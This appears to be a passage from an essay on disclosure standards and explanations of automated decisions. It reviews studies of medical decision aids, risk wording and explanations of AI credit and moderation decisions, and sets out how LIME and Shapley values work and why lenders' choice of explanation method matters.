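Stacey and colleagues also compared what patients chose. When a trial had not recorded the actual choice, they used what patients said they would choose. The 2017 results varied a lot from one decision to another.

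| Choice | Trials | Number choosing it, compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Major elective surgery | 18 | 14% fewer |
| PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer | 10 | 12% fewer |
| Starting a new diabetes drug | 4 | 65% more |
| Colon cancer screening | 10 | No clear difference |
| Genetic testing for breast cancer risk | 3 | No clear difference |
| Prenatal screening | 2 | No clear difference |

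The surgery result is barely distinguishable from no effect. The effect is clearer, a 16% reduction, when one trial is excluded. In that trial, women with a high-risk gene were more likely to choose preventive breast removal after using an aid. An earlier edition, by Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2014), found a larger drop of 21% across 15 trials. The diabetes figure is uncertain too, because it comes from only 447 people and none of the four trials found a clear effect by itself.

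Some individual trials found much bigger changes. Of adults who came to an emergency department with chest pain, 58% had a stress test after using an aid, compared with 77% under usual care. In a trial involving warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, 15 of 16 patients started the drug when doctors followed practice recommendations, but 4 of 16 did after using an aid. Two other trials involving similar drugs found no significant difference.

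These trials of decision aids show that fuller information can lead people towards a treatment as well as away from it. Lord Diplock claimed in *Sidaway* that mentioning a risk could only put a patient off a treatment she needed. The trials don't isolate the effect of such a warning, because the aids describe benefits as well as risks. Patients who used the aids chose surgery less often, but they did not seem to end up more anxious or in worse health, so there is no sign that the information frightened them away from operations they needed.

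These results apply best to decisions with more than one reasonable option, like the choice between surgery and active surveillance for Cohen's patient with prostate cancer. The reviewers left out trials of materials meant to get consent for a treatment the doctor had already recommended. In those cases patients may have less reason to change their minds.

It is also hard to tell which part of an aid produces its effects, since each one combines facts with help in thinking about them. The 2014 edition compared detailed aids with simple ones. The detailed aids raised knowledge by another 5.5 points, and in three trials 27% fewer women chose hormone therapy for the menopause when given a detailed aid rather than a simple one. More detail can therefore matter, though Stacey and colleagues concluded that little was known about how much detail an aid needs.

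### How a description changes the answer

Other experiments changed only the description of a risk. Coyle, Gillies and colleagues (2020) reviewed seven of them in *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials*. In each one, people read about a hypothetical medical trial and said whether they would take part, so their answers may differ from what they would do if the risk were real.

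In 2003, Treschan and colleagues asked 148 people about a trial of extra oxygen during surgery to prevent wound infections. They randomly gave each person one of three versions of the study plan.

| Description of the trial | People | Agreed to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Little if any risk or pain | 47 | 64% |
| Extra procedures that cause considerable pain | 51 | 35% |
| Extra procedures with a high risk of injury | 50 | 26% |

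The gap of 38 percentage points between the first and last rows shows that people respond strongly when they read about a serious risk. It does not show what happens when a doctor says nothing, because the first group read a reassurance. If patients take silence as reassurance, though, leaving out a serious risk could change many decisions.

Of the people who correctly understood the description, 49% agreed to take part, compared with 24% of those who did not. Understanding may have made people more willing, but those who already wanted to take part may have read more carefully.

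The wording of a risk can affect people's choices even when the risk stays the same. In an experiment by Berry and Hochhauser, 96 people read about the side effects of a skin drug. Half saw only words such as "common" and "rare", while the others also saw the percentages that European regulators attach to those words ("common" means 1–10%). People who saw only the words thought side effects were about three times as likely as the other group did, and were less willing to join a trial of the drug.

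Schwartz and Hasnain tested two versions of a consent form for a heart drug on 284 people. 35% agreed to take part when the form described the benefits as better chances of survival, and 59% agreed when it described them as a lower chance of death. Coyle and colleagues point out that many of the statements were vague, so readers may not have realised that the two versions described much the same drug. However, an experiment by Cheung and colleagues with 240 people found no difference in willingness between words, percentages and frequencies such as "1 in 40".

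Diplock wanted doctors to choose how to describe risks because he thought this required professional judgment. But a doctor who calls a risk "common" instead of "between 1 and 10 in 100" may frighten a patient without meaning to. It seems better to give both the word and the number, and to state the chances of survival and death together, than to leave the wording to habit.

### Patients who want the facts but follow the doctor

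For *Patient and general practitioner attitudes to taking medication to prevent cardiovascular disease* (2011), Gale, Greenfield and colleagues interviewed 17 patients in Birmingham, England, who had no heart disease but were likely to be at high risk of it. Researchers had shown the patients, in words, numbers and bar charts, how many people in 100 would have a heart attack or similar event within five years, with and without treatment. The treatment cut the risk by 30%, so a 10% risk would fall to 7%.

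Most patients welcomed the information because it made them feel involved. One said people have to rely on experts, "but you don't have to be led blindly". Yet these patients also said the information did not affect whether they would accept treatment. The great majority would do whatever their doctor recommended, including some who had said earlier they would take the drugs only if their risk was very high.

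This study is weaker evidence about behaviour than the decision-aid trials because it had no comparison group, 15 of the 17 patients were men, and people are not always right about what influences them. It still suggests that patients can value information for reasons other than choosing a treatment.

The researchers also interviewed 13 general practitioners. Most said they would try hard to change their own lifestyle before taking such drugs. One would prescribe them to patients with a five-year risk of only 3% but would take no preventive medicine himself. A patient who planned to follow that doctor's advice might care more about the doctor's own choice than about the bar chart. Similarly, a patient who defers to a doctor has a particular reason to want to know whether software shaped the doctor's advice.

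Older studies also suggest that patients often go ahead after an unsettling disclosure. *Informed consent and the family physician* (1981) describes 100 patients due to have an endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a tube with a camera down the throat. Of these patients, 64% said full disclosure helped them decide. It made 34% more apprehensive, but all of those patients consented. These results don't support William Spence's fear that a warning would scare patients away, although an endoscopy is much less frightening than spinal surgery.

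Patients sometimes sign a consent form without agreeing to the operation. *The patient and clinician experience of informed consent for surgery* (Convie, Carson and colleagues, 2020) reviews 16 qualitative studies, most based on interviews. One study asked 25 women about their gynaecological or obstetric surgery to find out why some women sign for an operation they do not want. A patient who signs under pressure and one who is convinced leave the same record, so counting signatures can hide the effect of what patients learned.

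### How much patients understand

Disclosure can affect a patient's choice only if the patient takes in what was disclosed. In a 2001 survey of US cancer patients who had just joined clinical trials, 29% wrongly believed that the treatment under study had been proven the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. About 64% did not recognise that taking part carried extra risks. Yet almost half had discussed the trial for an hour or more, and 90% were satisfied with the consent process, so patients can evidently feel well informed while misunderstanding something basic.

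Millum and Bromwich (2021) discuss this survey in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* What they call the standard view is that a researcher must disclose certain facts because a patient's consent is valid only if she understands them. On that view, many of the patients in the survey did not validly consent. Millum and Bromwich reject that conclusion and argue that disclosure and understanding are separate requirements.

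They imagine two patients who each agree to take an experimental drug. Both understand that it has risks A and B and may have others that are unknown. The drug also has risk C. The first patient's researcher has no way of knowing about C, while the second patient's researcher knows about it and says nothing. The first consent seems valid and the second does not, although both patients understand the same things. The second consent must therefore be invalid because of the researcher's silence, not the patient's ignorance.

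Millum and Bromwich conclude that disclosure mainly protects patients from a kind of illegitimate control. A researcher must share what she knows if she has reason to think it relevant and the patient would reasonably expect to hear it. The patient needs to understand much less: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to.

The example of the two imaginary patients is a strong argument that withholding a fact is wrong in itself. By the same reasoning, a lender that knew Maya's missed payments had decided her application would be wrong not to tell her, however little she understood about credit scoring. But the third item on the list of what a patient must understand is harder to apply than it looks. A patient who has forgotten a minor side effect still knows what she agreed to, but one who thinks an experimental treatment is the proven best one may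 not.

In *Reimagining Informed Consent*, Koch (2024) argues that US law encourages doctors to disclose too much, because a long form protects them in court even if it confuses the patient. She cites a study of more than 3,500 clinical decisions, only 9% of which met the researchers' criteria for informed decision-making. Koch would keep the reasonable-person standard for disclosure but also have courts consider whether the particular patient understood the risks, benefits and alternatives. Doctors could check this by asking patients to repeat the information in their own words.

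Her proposal would discourage forms that nobody can follow. It would also bring back the problem of hindsight, though a record of the patient repeating the information back would help. A larger difficulty is that patients given good information still don't understand all of it. Even with decision aids, patients in the 2017 edition scored only about 70 out of 100, so a court that insisted on full understanding would find many careful doctors at fault. The trials fit better with the draft US restatement that Hall describes, which requires a reasonable effort to convey the information.

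### Why an unchanged choice proves little

When a trial finds that the same number of patients chose surgery with and without a decision aid, individual patients may still have chosen differently. Suppose 100 hypothetical patients must choose between surgery and surveillance, and surgery suits the values of 50 of them while surveillance suits those of the other 50.

| | Without the information | With the information |
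|---|---|---|
| Surgery suits them, and they choose it | 25 | 40 |
| Surveillance suits them, but they choose surgery | 25 | 10 |
| **Total choosing surgery** | **50** | **50** |
| **Total whose choice suits them** | **50** | **80** |

The information helps 30 more people choose what suits them, but a researcher who counted only operations would see no effect. Something similar may have happened in a real trial from the 2017 edition. After using an aid, women at higher risk of breast cancer were more likely to say they would have a genetic test, while women at average risk were less likely to.

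Small trials can also miss real effects. The pooled result for genetic testing was almost no change, but the plausible range ran from 29% fewer tests to 38% more. Studies that look only at people's choices can miss misunderstandings. In an experiment on a hypothetical trial for a fatal nerve disease, Kim and colleagues told some people that benefit was "not guaranteed" and others that there was a "very small chance" of it. Willingness to join did not differ significantly, but the first group rated their chance of improving much higher.

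A patient who would have made the same choice anyway can still use what she learns. She can arrange time off work, watch for early signs of a complication, or look for a more experienced surgeon. Courts already recognise this when they treat a risk as material even though knowing about it would not have changed the patient's decision.

As Hatherley argues, a changed choice does not prove that a doctor owed the patient the information. In the heart-drug experiment, different wording raised agreement by 24 percentage points without adding any important new facts.

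### What the results mean for each standard

The trials are evidence against the professional-practice standard, because patients who received usual care knew less about their options than those given decision aids. Hall hopes that medical training is bringing professional custom closer to what patients want to know. But aids tested since 2015 also improved on usual care, as older ones had, which suggests that custom still fell short. The comparison is imperfect, since usual care sometimes meant no information, and some patients forget what their doctors tell them.

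Professionals may also misjudge which risks are too small to mention. In *Healthy individuals' perspectives on clinical research protocols and influences on enrollment decisions*, ordinary people and experts agreed only 26% of the time about studies with minimal risk. This supports Lord Scarman's view that doctors should not decide which risks a patient would care about.

Trials can replace some of a judge's guesswork in applying the reasonable-person standard. The results on elective surgery suggest that many patients would want to hear about more conservative options, because some choose them after hearing about them. A court should be more cautious when a trial finds no change, since patients may have changed their choices in opposite directions, leaving the average the same.

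The Birmingham interviews show differences between patients that an average hides. Two men had almost the same five-year risk, 12% and 13%. The first would have taken preventive drugs even if his risk had been only 3%, while the second wanted them only if his risk had been above 30%. A doctor could give both men the same figures, but under the particular-person standard she would also have to consider the second man's reluctance if she knew about it. She could tell him more about side effects and what he could achieve without drugs. Otherwise, he might accept the prescription simply because she recommended it.

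We can learn much less from these results about grounds for a challenge. The patients in these studies were deciding whether to accept a treatment, a test or a place in a trial, whereas Maya's lender has already decided. An explanation that taught her a lot about credit scoring would raise her knowledge score, but it would be inadequate if she still did not find the two errors on her record.

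## What explanations change after an AI's decision

In the decision-aid trials, researchers could count how many patients chose an operation. Most researchers who study AI explanations have instead asked people how fair an imaginary decision seems, or which explanation they like best. These answers don't show what people would do next. For example, Maya could think a letter about her debts is fair and still never check her credit record.

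Some researchers have studied the employee who makes the final decision. If a loan officer sees why a model gave Maya a low score and overrules it, the explanation has helped Maya even though she never read it.

### Whether the decision seems fair

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested four ways of explaining a computer's decision. In one scenario, an insurer's software denies a driver named Sarah the cheapest premium, and the insurer can explain this in one of four styles:

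- *Input influence* says how strongly each factor counted for or against her, like feature attribution.
- *Sensitivity* says how much each factor would have to differ to change the outcome, like a counterfactual explanation.
- *Case-based* describes a similar past customer, Claire, who had an accident the following year.
- *Demographic* gives statistics about people of the same age, sex or occupation.

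The researchers first asked 19 people to think aloud as they read such cases. Several objected to judging anyone by statistics about other people. They accepted a refusal more readily when the person could have done something differently. One participant approved of telling a refused borrower that another £2,000 of income would have been enough.

Two online experiments then gave different results. In one, 325 people each saw a single style of explanation, or none, across 12 cases, and the style made little difference to how fair the decisions seemed. In the other, 65 people compared all four styles for the same refusal, and the decision seemed least fair with case-based explanations, particularly compared with sensitivity ones. Maya will normally get one letter from one lender, so the experiment with a single style is closer to her situation.

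In *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, Langer and Valera asked 138 people to imagine that AI systems at five banks had refused them a home loan. Each participant read all five refusal letters in random order. One letter gave no reason, two named a factor such as "insufficient monthly income", and two suggested a change, either a 10% higher income or a 10% smaller loan. Participants rated each decision on scales from 1 to 5.

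| Rating | Any explanation, compared with none | Suggested change, compared with a named factor |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the information | +1.42 | +0.42 |
| Fairness of the decision | +1.05 | +0.32 |
| Attractiveness of the bank | +0.87 | +0.38 |
| Fairness of the procedure | +0.71 | +0.10 |

Langer and Valera conclude that any explanation is better than none. The effects are large, but they probably overstate the effect on someone who gets only one letter, because a letter without reasons looks especially bad beside four that give them. The suggested changes also told participants more about how the bank decided, so participants may have valued that detail rather than the advice.

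Useful advice can also annoy people. Participants thought asking for a smaller loan would be easier than earning more, yet they rated the bank that suggested it 0.2 points less attractive, presumably because they imagined that they needed the full amount.

A bigger problem is that a high fairness rating isn't always a good sign. If Maya's letter showed her that the lender had counted two missed payments that never happened, she would rate the decision as less fair, even though the letter had helped her by exposing the error. Binns and colleagues similarly warn about explanations that make a decision seem fairer by exploiting people's biases.

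In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021), 750 healthy people watched a video of a chatbot diagnosing either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much less common inflammation of arteries in the head. The chatbot gave one of three kinds of explanation or none. The explanations made no significant difference to people's trust for migraine, and the result for temporal arteritis was borderline (p = 0.09). The researchers suggest that explanations matter more when people know less about the disease, which is plausible, but a borderline result is weak support for it.

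### Which explanation people prefer

Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, had 698 people in the United States rank six explanations of an AI's decision. Each person considered one of six situations, such as a medical diagnosis, a film recommendation or a refused loan. Overall, people preferred a complete list of causes, but those who considered the refused loan favoured a counterfactual explanation and a comparison with someone who had got the loan.

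*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) reports two further studies in which counterfactuals were unpopular unless they followed a bad outcome. That makes sense, since a successful loan applicant has little use for a list of changes that would have led to a rejection.

Ramon and colleagues also compared three-factor explanations with six-factor ones and found that people could tolerate the longer ones. This is mild evidence against the CFPB's view that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, although people may like a longer list without using it. For loans, people preferred specific facts to broad categories, which supports Kerry Thornhill's complaint about notices that mention only "employment information".

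People's preferences can reflect what they already believe. About a fifth of Ahn and Alikhani's participants justified their ranking by naming factors they considered important or unnecessary. In the loan scenario, one wrote that "income matters". This is another reason not to choose Maya's letter by surveying applicants, since she most needs to hear about something she doesn't expect.

People may want instructions as well as a target. Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, asked 54 people to rank three explanations for each of 15 loan decisions. Participants ranked a specific instruction, such as "pay off your car loan", first about 50% of the time, and a general one, such as "reduce your total debt", first 26% of the time. They ranked a plain counterfactual, such as the income the customer would have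 needed, first 24% of the time. But the participants were playing loan officers choosing what to tell a customer. Customers may not welcome the same instructions, and some participants thought it impolite to tell someone to change jobs.

A less familiar kind of explanation, which researchers call a *semi-factual*, describes a change that would have made no difference. Maya's lender could write, "Even with only one missed payment, we would still have refused you." *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) found that people preferred semi-factuals that also mentioned another factor behind the result, which for Maya could be her high debts. She would learn that correcting one record is not enough, which an ordinary counterfactual might leave out.

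These rankings show which explanation people like best but not how much they would give up to get one. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) examines this trade-off in an experiment with 1,919 US job seekers. Each made eight choices between pairs of imaginary hiring systems whose features varied at random.

| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the chance that people chose it |
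|---|---|
| It wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | +28.5 points |
| A human makes the final decision | +27.2 points |
| A human reviews rejections on request | +15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 points |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | +6.8 points |

An explanation made a clear difference, but less than half as much as having a human decide. Its value stayed about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If people wanted explanations mainly to catch mistakes, we would expect them to value explanations more at the higher error rate. The result fits Menon and colleagues' view that explanations are valuable because they treat the person as capable of deliberating.

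The study is weaker evidence against the view that people are owed grounds for a challenge. The job seekers read that the explanation would be "meaningful", but they didn't read that it would help them reverse a rejection. Even the best system was wrong about one qualified applicant in ten, so everyone had some reason to want protection from errors.

Some people want a decision-maker who can bend the rules. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US. Participants thought AI was good at applying rigid criteria but largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgments. They felt it lacked what the paper calls "negotiability", the ability to go beyond the formal criteria. Daniel, who missed his payments because he was ill, needs a decision-maker with this ability more than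 a clearer account of the scorecard.

Woodruff and colleagues also describe an earlier UK study in which people valued accuracy more than explanations in healthcare, but not in the other situations they considered. London's argument that accuracy can matter more than an explanation may therefore match what patients want but not what loan applicants want.

### Spotting the lender's mistake

The experiment closest to Maya's problem comes from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five imaginary credit decisions each. Participants put themselves in the applicant's place, accepted or challenged each decision, and earned money for correct answers.

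Some of the decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data. Others were wrong because its rule was faulty, for instance because it ignored a relevant fact about the applicant. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations:

- all the data available to the algorithm
- the factors that mattered to its decisions
- a combination of the two
- the same combination, plus the exact rule the algorithm had applied

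On average, people judged the decisions best when they saw all the data and nothing else. This explanation helped them challenge faulty rules, but it made incorrect data harder to spot. It could therefore make it harder for Maya to find her lender's mistake, which is in the data.

Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons why extra information can do harm. People may overlook an error when they have more to read. They may also, when they know the rule, check whether the algorithm followed it instead of asking whether the rule is good. If the first reason is right, the lender can still show Maya her data, but it should put the two missed payments where she will notice them and ask her whether they are correct.

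People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident that they could judge its decisions, but on average they were worse at judging them. A lender that asked applicants which letter helped them most could therefore pick one that made them worse at finding mistakes. It would do better to test whether applicants find errors it has planted in sample letters.

The experiment is a limited guide to real refusals. Everyone got some kind of explanation, so the results don't show whether an explanation is better than none. Participants could also see the applicant's correct details, whereas Maya must rely on her memory and her bank statements, though she knows her own bills better than a stranger would. Participants could challenge a decision with a click, while a real dispute takes time and can cost money.

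### What people do after hearing the reasons

No published field trial appears to measure whether explanations lead people refused by an AI to appeal, correct their records or reapply successfully. Stewart's court cases don't count as one, because nobody decided at random who would get an explanation. The closest evidence comes from people whose posts moderators had removed from Reddit, a discussion website, and from people repaying student loans.

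*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined 32 million Reddit posts. When moderators explained why they had removed a post, they were less likely to remove the same user's later posts. Explanations from human moderators worked no better than those from bots, so anyone who has to explain thousands of decisions may be able to automate the explanations.

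The study measured real behaviour, but it was not a randomised experiment. Moderators may have made more effort to explain removals to users who seemed willing to learn. The behaviour is also closer to recourse than to contestation, because a user who learns the rule can follow it next time, just as Maya could pay down her debts. The study does not show whether explanations help people prove that a removal was wrong.

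Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts (*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, 2019). Of these users, 37% did not understand why their post had been removed, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say that they would post again.

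Explanations can also influence bystanders who see them. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, studied two large Reddit communities and found that users who saw explanations of why other people's posts were removed later posted more. A lender's refusal letters are private, so other applicants learn nothing from them.

More detail does not always help. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Users complied more after moderation by bots than by humans. Longer explanations worked in routine cases but could backfire after serious violations. The findings about wording are less certain than those about bots, because only 33 of the 480 combinations tested remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

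*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports a randomised trial of more than 400,000 US student-loan borrowers. Some of them received messages saying they could look up their FICO score, a widely used credit score. These borrowers made slightly fewer late payments, and their scores rose slightly. In a survey of some participants, those who got the messages were less likely to overestimate their scores, which may explain these changes.

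This trial is the best evidence that information about a credit assessment can change what borrowers do. But these borrowers had not just been refused a loan, and the main information they received was a score rather than the reasons for a decision. The trial supports telling Daniel his credit standing, but it provides little evidence about whether Maya would find the errors on her record.

### What the human decision-maker does

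Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied people acting as loan officers for a private US lender. Their decisions could determine who received real $10,000 loans. An AI labelled one borrower as low-risk and another as high-risk. In the registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), about 2,500 participants would either follow the AI and approve one borrower or override it and approve both.

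Some explanations showed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being non-White or female. Participants who saw these explanations were more likely to override the AI, even though its recommendation would have made the most profit. The explanations changed decisions about other people's loans, not just ratings.

However, only about 45% of participants in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* chose to see an explanation, while about 80% chose to see the risk scores. Some participants earned a bigger bonus if the loans were repaid. In a version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness, these participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than those whose pay did not depend on repayment. The gap almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and sex with irrelevant details. People seem to have skipped the explanation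 to avoid learning something uncomfortable, rather than to avoid extra reading.

Chan's second experiment is relevant to Daniel's case. Participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay for an explanation of whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time and earning a professional certificate.

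After this news, the amount participants would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%, although the explanation should have become more valuable. If the gap was the reason for the label, the AI had probably misjudged the borrower, but otherwise the certificate mattered much less. The amount rose only when the researchers guided participants through this reasoning, and then by 23.7%.

A loan officer who hears that Daniel was ill also needs an explanation, because the illness matters only if the missed payments lowered his score enough to cause the refusal. The participants were online volunteers, and professional loan officers may do better, but showing the lender's reviewers the explanation automatically would be safer than waiting for them to ask.

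Showing reviewers an explanation can also make their decisions worse. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a study by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington, in which 228 experienced evaluators assessed innovation proposals. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a recommendation alone to pass or reject a proposal brought the evaluators closer to the judgments of four experts, but adding an explanation written by a language model eliminated this improvement.

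The harm was greatest when the AI recommended rejection. When shown an explanation, evaluators became more willing to reject proposals, including many that the experts wanted to advance. If the same happens in lending, a fluent account of Maya's "poor payment history" could lead a reviewer to skip her bank statements.

The content of the explanations may account for the difference between the two studies. Chan's participants learned that the AI had used race or sex, which gave them a reason to distrust its recommendation, whereas the language model's text gave evaluators reasons to accept its recommendation. A reviewer probably needs facts that could show that the AI is wrong more than a defence of its conclusion.

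Showing people what influenced an AI's decision does not always help them catch its mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to work out why patients in written cases had acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw a map of the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, which could have revealed that it was relying on the wrong areas. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

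In his pneumonia example, Kiener assumed that a doctor would notice something was wrong if she saw that asthma had lowered a patient's predicted risk. Perhaps she would, because a sentence about asthma is easier to question than a coloured patch on an X-ray. But the clinicians' results are a reason to test this before relying on it. Samuel's doctor might see an explanation of the software's recommendation and still miss that the software works badly for his group.

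Changing how people work with an AI may help more than giving them extra text. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in lending in which "structured disagreement" between people and the algorithm reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. The improvement came from correcting cases where the two disagreed, not from making approval easier for everyone.

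### Ratings, acts and the missing trial

The table separates the effects of explanations on people's opinions from the effects on their behaviour. The FCA's results fall between the two, because its participants earned real money for judging imaginary decisions.

| What people saw | Ratings or preferences | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| The factor behind a refusal | Fairer than no reason | None measured |
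| A counterfactual or advice | Popular after a refusal | None measured |
| All the data an algorithm could use | Not the main measure | Better at challenging faulty rules, worse at spotting wrong data |
| Why moderators removed a post | Removal seemed fairer | Fewer later removals |
| A credit score | Not the main measure | Slightly fewer late payments |
| Penalties for race or sex, shown to the person deciding | Not the main measure | More overrides |
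| A language model's reasons, shown to the person deciding | Not the main measure | More wrongful rejections |
| An X-ray map, shown to clinicians | Not the main measure | No significant protection from a biased model |

A lender could run the missing trial itself. It would send half of its refused applicants the usual two reasons. It would send the other half a letter that lists each missed payment with its date and account, and says whether the decision would have changed without them. The lender would then count how many refusals it reversed in each group.

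Suppose the true rates are 2% with the usual letter and 3% with the fuller one. The lender would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large lender could find enough refused applicants within months.

Counting disputes instead of reversals would be easier but misleading. If a letter persuaded Daniel to dispute two accurate records, the number of disputes would rise, but he would be £50 worse off.

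## Whether the explanation is true of the system

The fuller letter in that trial could help Maya only if it were true. All three disclosure standards, and the view that the lender owes her grounds for a challenge, depend on the lender knowing why its system refused her. The lender can read the reasons directly from a scorecard, but it has to estimate them for a complex model. If it uses a language model, it may have only the text the model produced about its own decision.

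### Several true reasons

Maya's lender knows exactly how it reached 424 points, but it still has to choose which true explanation to send her. A letter about a 36% debt ratio would lead her to cut her debt payments, while one about the missed payments would lead her to the errors on her credit record. The lender could also truthfully write that she would have scored 464 with five years at her address instead of one, in which case she could stay there for four more years.

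At present the lender chooses which letter to send. US rules allow more than one way of picking the principal reasons, and the Court of Justice did not specify which changes a counterfactual must mention. The lender has some reason to prefer the letter about debt, since a dispute takes up staff time and might show that the lender made a mistake. Maya can choose for herself only if she sees both of the first two letters, and a lender that uses a scorecard can send them together at almost no extra cost.

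Each of these letters would at least work if Maya acted on it, because her points are added into one total and a big enough gain on one factor makes up for the others. Many organisations instead use separate rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the US that has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home. Either fact rules the family out. A language model explained the refusal by pointing to the assets. That was true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

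A reason here means a set of facts that is enough for a refusal, when no smaller part of it would be. Changing the facts given in an explanation can reverse the refusal only if they include at least one fact from every reason. When two reasons have no fact in common, changing only the facts in one of them always leaves the refusal in place.

Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on refusals under seven sets of rules, including rules for food assistance and student aid. Of the explanations that gave one true reason in full, 37% were bad advice, because the person would still have been refused after acting on them. Checking whether the stated reason was correct identified these failures no better than chance. The strongest models gave usable explanations for 92–99% of refusals with several reasons, and asking for every rule that applied helped the weaker models. The cases came from all possible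 combinations of facts rather than from real applicants, so the 37% does not measure how often this happens to people.

### How LIME and Shapley values work

Suppose Maya's lender replaces the scorecard with a complex model that estimates her risk of default. Nobody can see the reasons for a decision by looking at such a model, so the lender uses software to estimate how much each input mattered. Two popular methods are LIME and Shapley values. Shapley values come from a game theory formula for dividing a joint payoff among players.

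LIME takes five steps:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of Maya by randomly changing her figures.
2. Run the lender's model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble her.
4. Find the simple weighted sum that best reproduces the model's results for those copies.
5. Use the weights in that sum as the influence of each input.

Shapley values instead compare Maya with other applicants. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model uses only her debt ratio and missed payments, and gives these results.

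| Applicants included | Average estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% |
| Those with Maya's debt ratio | 14% |
| Those with two missed payments | 18% |
| Those with both | 40% |

Maya's risk is 30 percentage points above average, and the method divides those points between the two inputs. Taking her debt ratio into account first adds 4 points (from 10 to 14), while taking it into account after the missed payments adds 22 (from 18 to 40). The Shapley value for debt is the average of the two, 13. For missed payments the two figures are 8 and 26, so the value is 17. The two Shapley values add up to the 30 points.

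Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the general formula for an input j:

φⱼ = sum over all sets S of the other inputs: [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and v(S) is the average estimate for people who match Maya on the inputs in S. The second bracket is how much input j changes the estimate once the inputs in S are known, and the first bracket gives every order of adding the inputs equal weight. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so the software usually uses only a sample of them.

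### Why the methods disagree

The two methods measure different things. Suppose the estimated risk climbs steeply until the debt ratio reaches 40% and then levels off. Maya is at 45%, on the flat part. Most of the altered copies that resemble her have about the same risk whatever their debts, so LIME gives debt a weight near zero. The Shapley value for debt is still 13 points, because she has far more debt than the average applicant. Both results describe the model correctly, but they would lead to different letters, and she would not learn from either one that paying off debt won't lower her estimated risk until her ratio falls below 40%.

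In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. One described two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it.

The researchers then compared six explanation methods on several datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some people. The conflicts were generally worse on a set of German loan records with 20 inputs. But when the inputs were regions of a photograph, LIME and a version of Shapley values agreed closely.

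Practitioners had no accepted way to settle conflicts between explanations. In a second study, 14 practitioners had encountered such conflicts at work. Seven relied on a personal rule of thumb, such as a favourite method, five described no way of resolving the conflicts, and only two suggested measuring which explanation matched the model better. If competent practitioners work this way, the professional-practice standard would protect a lender whichever method it picked.

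### Picking the convenient explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that the freedom to choose how an explanation is produced matters most when those giving and receiving it want different things. A company that builds software to detect skin cancer wants doctors to understand it, but a bank that has refused a loan would rather give an explanation that nobody can use against it. The bank can influence the explanation through its choice of method, the method's settings, the model itself and the people it compares the applicant with.

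The last of these is easy to see in Maya's case. The table shows her Shapley values, in percentage points, for three comparison groups, using the same model and invented figures as before.

| Comparison group | Debt ratio | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | +13 | +17 |
| Applicants with her debt ratio | 0 | +26 |
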